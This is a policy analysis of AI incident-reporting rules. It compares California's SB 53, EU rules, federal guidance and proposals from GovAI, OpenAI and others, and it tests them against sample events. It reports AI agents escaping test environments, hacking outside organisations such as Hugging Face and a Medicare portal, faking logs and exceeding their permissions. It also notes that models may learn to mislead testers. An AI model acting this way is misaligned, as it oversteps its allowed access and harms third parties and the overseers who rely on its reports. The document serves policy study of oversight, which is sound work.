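The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required reports of certain crashes since 2021. Its order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. Gailmard and colleagues praise its one-day deadline for helping the agency identify software faults quickly. NHTSA had relaxed the rule by the time their paper appeared.

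Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a minor crash of an automated vehicle that causes $1,000 or less in property damage. For driver-assistance systems, a crash is no longer reportable just because a vehicle was towed. NHTSA said it wanted to focus on critical safety information and remove unnecessary or duplicative requirements.

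Companies gained time to investigate before reporting, and they no longer have to report minor incidents such as a robotaxi doing $600 of damage to a bollard. NHTSA lost some early warnings and some data on minor crashes. Trends also became harder to interpret, because a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could be due to safer driving or to the new threshold.

Minor crashes can reveal faults worth fixing. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 robotaxis after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which had injured anyone. Some of those collisions might still be reportable, since a damaged sensor can easily cost more than $1,000, but a collision that only scratched the paint might not be.

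NHTSA's revised threshold is still very low by the standards of AI law. SB 53's figure for catastrophic property damage is a million times higher. Companies can apply NHTSA's threshold with a repair estimate, so the rule became narrower without becoming vague.

### Device reports that the public could not see

The FDA tried to reduce its workload by changing how companies reported events, without changing which events they reported. From the late 1990s, its Alternative Summary Reporting programme let some device manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of a separate report for each event. The FDA kept the summaries in an internal database, apart from the public one that doctors and researchers use.

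In March 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that companies had sent at least 1.1 million incidents to the internal database since 2016. For 2016, for example, the public database held fewer than 100 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the internal one held nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public record would have seen about 1% of the total and might well have concluded that the staplers rarely failed.

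The FDA ended the programme that year and published millions of the old reports. Under a newer programme, which began in 2018, it still lets manufacturers of many devices combine similar malfunctions in one report, but these reports are public and must give the number of events. Companies must report deaths and serious injuries individually.

The old programme saved effort. An official learns little from the 5,000th description of a staple that failed to close, and one summary with a count of 5,000 is quicker to read. A summary leaves out some detail, such as whether the failures all happened in one kind of operation. But the main damage came from secrecy, because surgeons were not warned and outside researchers could not notice what the agency had missed.

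This example supports grouping AI events by their underlying flaw, which would keep the workload down even under a broad definition. It also raises a concern about confidentiality. SB 53 keeps individual reports from the public, so outsiders could not do for AI what the journalists did for staplers.

### A handful of large developers

A broad definition would be a modest burden for the largest AI developers. Suppose one of them had to report 80 events a year, about the number of losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI, and each report took engineers, lawyers and managers a total of 40 hours at $200 an hour. The reports would cost $640,000 a year, or about 0.13% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a large developer under SB 53.

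Developers would collect much of the information anyway. Bommasani and colleagues, writing about transparency in general, note that companies already produce many of the relevant facts for their own operations. A developer that investigates an escaped agent has to find out which model was involved, what it did and how it got out, so copying the answers into a form adds little work.

Automated logs can also add to the burden. If the definition covered every attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions, and one badly configured agent tried to open the same forbidden file 50,000 times overnight, software could file 50,000 reports with almost no effort from the developer. The agency would then have to sort them. Counting by flaw rather than by attempt would reduce them to one report.

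The complaint about short deadlines is more reasonable, because in the first 72 hours the engineers who understand an incident best are usually the ones trying to stop it. Fein and colleagues report that when participants at the CIRCIA meetings pressed CISA on this, it replied that organisations could send what they knew and add the rest later. That helps, but much less if organisations have to give a full technical account in the first report.

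Broader reporting would also create a security risk. Some participants at the meetings warned that CISA would collect details of many organisations' systems, controls and unfixed weaknesses in one place. A collection of reports on how agents had escaped from test environments would be just as attractive to an attacker, which is another reason to keep such reports short.

Developers' most serious objection is probably that each report exposes them to legal risk. A broader definition increases that risk, but lawmakers can reduce it by limiting how reports may be used. CIRCIA would prevent the government from using submitted reports as evidence in enforcement actions, although Poireault notes that this protection does not cover the underlying incident.

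### Deployers, small firms and short-staffed agencies

The argument from burden is much stronger for companies that build products on other companies' models. CRN's *CISA*, a news report on the proposed cyber rule, says that 310,855 (98%) of the 316,244 organisations the rule would cover count as small. A rule for AI deployers could cover a similar mix of a few large firms and many clinics, shops and schools.

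If 50,000 small deployers each spent 10 hours learning a new AI rule, at $60 an hour, it would cost them $30 million in total before they reported anything. If ten frontier developers each spent 1,000 hours, at $200 an hour, it would cost them $2 million. Small deployers are also less likely to have good logs or staff who can tell a model's fault from their own. Gailmard and colleagues suggest adjusting the duties to an organisation's size, technical skill and access to the model's outputs.

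Many deployers already have to report the same events to someone else. Poireault cites 72,000 defence contractors that already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense and would also come under CIRCIA. CIRCIA exempts an organisation that has given another federal agency substantially similar information, but Fein and colleagues say the proposed rule did not name any existing requirement that would qualify. A clinic could have the same problem if a bad answer from its assistant fell under device law, privacy law and a new AI law. Gailmard and colleagues would extend existing systems where possible, so that AI failures in medical devices went to the FDA and those in aviation to the confidential system that pilots use.

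Agencies also have limited money and staff. CISA has a budget of just under $3 billion and asked for an additional $116 million to carry out CIRCIA, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*. In September 2026, it was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies while finishing the CIRCIA rule (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

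Government bodies that specialise in AI have had far less money. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues, who add that states have even fewer resources. Several commenters on the draft California Report doubted that the state had the expertise to regulate AI. Some thought weak capacity could make new rules ineffective or even counterproductive.

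If 10 frontier developers each reported 80 events a year, an agency would receive 800 reports. At CISA's average of $5,700 each, handling them would cost about $4.6 million, nearly half of the institute's 2024 budget. The true cost could be higher or lower, because CISA's average includes technology and staff for a much larger system.

Investigating reports would take more work than reading them. At two hours each, 800 reports would take one official about a year to read. If 10 of them each needed 500 hours of investigation, the agency would need three more people, all specialists whom AI companies would also like to hire. A small office could therefore manage a fairly broad definition if it applied only to frontier developers. But if 50,000 deployers each filed one report a year, the agency would need 59 people just to read them.

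## Which changes to the definitions have been proposed?

Most proposals would widen the definition only for frontier developers, which avoids having to collect reports from thousands of clinics and shops. OpenAI has asked California to cover one more kind of event. GovAI, a think tank, has proposed requiring developers to report near misses in general. The White House has asked for more than either OpenAI or GovAI, but in much vaguer terms.

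### Compulsory reports for severe events, voluntary ones for the rest

In 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026, Gailmard and colleagues proposed one of the more detailed reporting systems. Under their proposal, the main AI developers would have to report severe events, such as security breaches, that pose a clear risk to the public or to wider systems. Companies that build on the models and people who use them could report voluntarily, including on less serious harm. Existing agencies would receive the reports where possible, and a central AI office or a team from several agencies could coordinate.

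Under this design, an event could be reportable even if it injured no one and caused no catastrophe, whereas SB 53 requires one or the other for most events. Someone would have to judge whether the event posed a clear risk. An agent breaking into a hospital's records would surely qualify. If it used the same method on a hobbyist's empty server, the developer could argue that the risk was not clear, although officials would want to know about the method in both cases.

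Gailmard and colleagues propose making the definition easy to change in case the first version is badly drawn. Legislators could let the agency update the list of reportable events itself, or give the rules an expiry date that forces a review.

The proposal calls for both tiers because voluntary systems can miss many events even when the law protects people who report. Existing protections also tend to favour voluntary reporters. In the paper's comparison of 11 reporting systems, the FDA's drug system shields doctors and other providers from civil liability for voluntary reports, but the comparison lists no such shield for manufacturers, who must report. A similar AI law would protect the clinic but not the developer, which usually knows more and has more to lose.

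The design would leave out most test results because Gailmard and colleagues treat a report as a response to something that has happened. They consider tying reports to events an advantage over periodic self-assessments, which give companies more discretion over what to disclose.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, focuses on implementing SB 53 well. It concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

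Triage could help the state learn about more incidents without an amendment to the law. Cal OES could accept, record and count a report about an agent that faked its logs without first deciding whether the law required the report. But this would depend on developers choosing to send such reports.

The Carnegie report offers an informed view of SB 53, but not an outsider's. One of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the California Report that inspired the law and now works at Anthropic.

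### Loss of control that injures nobody

On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web. The company had opposed California's first attempt at such a law and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

OpenAI wants SB 53 to apply before release, while a company is training and testing a frontier model. The company would have to watch for one kind of serious incident, in which a model's behaviour "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. Legislators would also have to add this kind of incident to the list of critical safety incidents before companies had to report it to Cal OES.

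The word "could" makes this wording fairly broad, because an agent that tried to break in and failed might qualify. Other words narrow it a good deal:

- The target must be a third party, so an agent that took over OpenAI's own systems, or weakened its monitoring, would not count.
- The agent must get past security controls, so the visa forms would not count, because anyone could fill them in.
- Confidential information must be at risk, so an agent that shut down a water utility's pumps without reading any private files would not count.

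The wording fits the attack on Hugging Face almost perfectly, but it doesn't fit most of the year's other incidents well. OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that get around internal security controls. That protection might prevent some of the incidents that the wording excludes, but it would not require anyone to report them.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the request directly to the attack. Some critics consider the request self-serving. The Next Web cites the cynical reading of Pranav Dixit, a Business Insider journalist, that OpenAI gets to advertise how well its unreleased models can hack and then takes credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, teased the company about its history but welcomed the specific request. He wrote that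 the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, so it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

OpenAI's motives are a reason to read its wording closely, but the gap in the law is still real. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for a simpler rule that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

### Near misses and protection for candour

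Two of GovAI's seven recommendations to policymakers in the American states and the EU would change which events must be reported. One would add near misses to mandatory reporting, and the other would include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would still file the reports, presumably with the same authorities as now.

The second change would have more effect in the EU than in California. California's SB 53 already covers models in internal use, but it excludes most break-ins during tests because they don't cause the harm it requires. In the EU, the change would settle whether the reporting duty covers a model that no customer has used.

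The other five recommendations concern what happens around a report. GovAI wants:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions;
- rules on which data developers must preserve;
- trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some protection to developers that report early and candidly;
- plans to fix failures, with checks that developers carry them out and share the lessons.

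Attribution affects whether an incident is reported. If a victim cannot tell whose agent broke in, it does not know who to tell, and the developer may never discover that there is an incident to report. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Hoefer warns that a candid report also helps plaintiffs and prosecutors, and the same is true of reports on near misses. GovAI's safe harbour is meant to address this. GovAI also suggests a pilot, which seems sensible because too much protection could let a careless developer escape penalties by reporting its own carelessness.

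Definitions of a near miss also differ in which outcome the event must have come close to. The voluntary guidance that three federal agencies released in October defines a "control near-miss" as an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A control incident doesn't have to harm anyone, so a control near-miss can be far from causing harm. Suppose an agent finds an unguarded route out of its sandbox and starts to use it, but the test ends before it gets out. This would probably be a near miss under the guidance, but it might not be under the EU's Code, where the criterion is whether a *serious incident* could have followed. The agent might have done nothing harmful once it was out.

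### What the White House has asked for

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa forms. The next day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies had to disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The task force's statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the demand as covering any instance of rogue behaviour involving the companies' products.

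At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system. Stan reports that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. The task force also started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a study of AI risks that will cover "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

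Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out, so the demand relies on political pressure. That may be enough for companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House, but it does not define what their engineers should report.

"Jailbreaks" is the hardest item on Michael's list to apply. A jailbreak is a way of wording one or more requests so that a model ignores its safety training. Users of a popular chatbot may find a great many, some of which produce nothing worse than a rude poem. If each one counted, the system would fill up with trivial reports. Requiring reports only of new methods for getting seriously dangerous help from a model would be much more manageable.

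The October guidance draws a clearer line, but in a different place. Hoefer explains that an agent's actions do not count as a control incident if an attacker was mainly directing them. For example, if hidden instructions on a web page made an agent send a customer's files to a thief, this would not be a control incident. It would still be a hack, which belongs in Michael's reporting system, but a developer following the guidance alone might not report it to him.

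Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Requiring reports of more events would not fix this by itself, because a report to an agency helps the company under attack only if somebody passes the warning on. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after finding that its agent had breached Australia's Medicare portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

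In November the task force addressed companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the task force recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also called for clearer and less duplicative reporting requirements. The flexibility would suit a company in Hugging Face's position. It is less clear whether it would help a developer whose own agent carried out the attack, and near-miss reporting depends on developers.

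### What Congress might require

Congress could turn these requests into law, and its members have proposed several ways for the government to learn about dangerous models.

The most direct proposal is a bill from 25 June 2026. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes it as requiring developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to report these even if no event had occurred, much as drug companies have to report alarming laboratory findings. Like any rule on test findings, it would need fixed thresholds or forecasts to separate dangerous results from ordinary progress.

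The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July, would require incident reports, risk assessments and independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size. Obernolte describes the reporting duty as covering "serious safety incidents" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That phrase could describe California's present list or something far broader, so the scope of the duty would depend on how the phrase is defined.

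The lawmakers' July summary presented uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws. Under that version, California could still require more reporting if Congress adopted a narrow trigger.

Two other proposals would rely less on developers' reports. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could ask about a jump in hacking skill before release, though perhaps months after the developer began using the model internally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might see a surprising test result the same day, without anyone having to decide whether it was an incident.

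The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would benefit victims, but it would give developers more reason to worry about what they write in reports. The evaluators would partly offset this, because the government would rely less on developers being candid.

None of these proposals is close to taking effect. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, including one with incident-reporting duties, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). According to Transformer, none of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals was law by 4 December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

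### Smaller models and the companies that use them

In an October memo, Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, propose changing New York's law to judge models by their autonomy, setting and tools instead of the computing used to train them. They would also extend incident reporting along the whole supply chain to include open-weight models, whose use developers cannot observe.

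Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold in New York's law, and a bank lets it move money between accounts. The law would not apply to this model, however much damage it did, but would cover a model above the threshold that only summarised documents. Matias and Zhang's criteria would put more weight on what a model is allowed to do than on how much computation was used to train it.

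Matias and Zhang's autonomy-based approach would be harder to apply than a threshold based on training compute. A developer can count training operations and know before release whether the law applies. Autonomy has no such unit, and the same model can be a harmless writing aid in one office and run the payroll in another. Many small deployers would have to work out whether they were covered. Matias and Zhang propose building infrastructure to reduce the cost of reporting. This would help deployers file reports but not recognise incidents, which is harder.

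They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They argue that there is no reliable scientific method for minimising this. If so, a trigger that depends on showing that a model deceived someone will miss cases where the deception worked. A trigger based on what an agent did to outside systems is safer, because the victim may have its own logs.

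Matias and Zhang add that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for incident reports and for the analysis that follows them. NIST's list of future work includes updating its guidelines for responding to cyber incidents and creating new resources for model developers. Common standards would make reports easier to compare, but legislators would still have to decide which events must be reported.

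### Sacramento, Albany and Brussels

California received OpenAI's request in the last days of its legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that the state could act in time. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still described the state's definition of a critical safety incident as narrow and found that no breakout had clearly met it.

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can impose further reporting requirements, so it could adopt part of Matias and Zhang's memo without waiting for the legislature. It could fairly easily ask developers for more information about agents. Covering models below the computing threshold would be harder, because the legislature wrote that threshold into the law.

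The EU has gone further by testing its existing rules. According to Fischer and Presta, after OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack on Hugging Face, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. To penalise OpenAI for a poor incident report, the Commission would probably have to show that the attack was a serious incident. A court challenge could then produce a binding interpretation, which the Commission's guidelines cannot provide.

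### The proposals applied to five events

The following five events show where the proposals differ:

1. During a test, an agent breaks into an outside company and reads confidential files. Nobody is hurt, and the agent does not deceive its developer.
2. A small company's health chatbot, which runs on a frontier model, tells a woman to stop taking her heart medicine. She does so and dies.
3. A user asks a model for help with making a chemical weapon, and the model refuses.
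4. Researchers expect a new model to break into about 15 of 50 practice servers, and it breaks into 30.
5. A thief copies a frontier model's weights, and nobody knows of any misuse.

The table includes California's law and the EU's Code for comparison. "Yes" means the event would fall within the trigger, though the Code and the October guidance are voluntary. For OpenAI's proposal, "Yes" applies only if legislators require the conduct to be reported as well as monitored.

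| Rule or proposal | 1. Breach during a test | 2. Death after a chatbot conversation | 3. Refused weapons request | 4. Jump in hacking skill | 5. Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 now | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU Code now | Yes | Yes, once the developer learns of it and suspects a link | No | No | Yes |
| Gailmard and colleagues | Yes | Arguable for the developer; voluntary for the deployer and family | No | No | Yes, if the public risk is clear |
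| GovAI | Yes | No change from present law | No | Probably not | Probably, as a near miss |
| OpenAI's request | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| White House task force | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes, as a breach |
| October federal guidance | Yes | No | No | No | No, because a human took them |

All the proposals in the table would cover the breach, so there is wide agreement that loss of control should be reportable even without an injury. There is less agreement on who should report it. Fischer and Presta describe a case where Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. In that case, a reporting duty that falls only on the developer would work only if the lab told Google promptly.

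The year's breakouts have strongly shaped the debate. Most of the 2026 proposals concern agents that escape or attack, and would do little about the death involving bad advice from a deployer's chatbot. Gailmard and colleagues come closest to covering it. They suggest the FDA's categories, which class a death as serious, as a guide to what should be reportable first. But one death may not show a clear public risk, and the deployer, which is more likely to hear of it, would not have to report it. Matias and Zhang's supply-chain reporting would address that gap if the definition of an incident also covered a single death.

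None of the proposals would require a report for each refused request. They differ on cases where the model answers and something else prevents the harm. If a user got working instructions for a weapon and the police happened to arrest him before he used them, GovAI's near-miss rule should cover the failure. The October guidance would not cover it, because the model did what the user told it to.

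The jump in hacking skill falls outside most of these triggers because nothing has gone wrong. The June House bill would cover it if breaking into 30 of 50 servers counted as a dangerous capability. Under the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, the government could learn of it through approvals and evaluators, without a reporting trigger.

The most surprising gap in OpenAI's request is the theft of model weights by a person (last column). The request covers only what a model might do to a third party, so if someone stole the weights, the developer would have nothing to report until someone was hurt. A short phrase in the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered the theft.

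### The case for leaving the definition alone

One argument for keeping the present text is that it is new. New York and Illinois have not started collecting reports, and Cal OES has yet to publish its first annual summary. Ziosi and colleagues warn that, with a technology changing this fast, a premature response can entrench policies that do not work, but delay can leave society exposed to serious risks. If legislators rewrite a definition after each incident, it could become a list of recent accidents, and OpenAI's wording shows how easily that could happen.

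Another argument against expanding the definition is that the three states share nearly the same one, so a developer can train its staff on one list. If California alone added several kinds of event, a developer would have to check everything that went wrong against two definitions. OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states move in compatible directions until their protections become a national standard. Coordination is a fair concern, but the states would be just as well coordinated if all three made the same change.

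Supporters of a narrow rule can also point to what companies have disclosed without one. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let outsiders investigate, and Anthropic published an analysis of its own incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's argument for voluntary channels depends on such openness, and the Forum fears that broad mandatory triggers would discourage it.

Voluntary disclosure has been uneven, however. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to disclose Gemini's three hacks, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government testers, breached companies and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

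That weakens the argument for waiting, which depends on reports under the current definition showing whether it needs to change. If no breakout clearly qualifies, another year of those reports may show very little. California could partly address this by keeping its definition for now and asking developers to report how many events fell just outside it.
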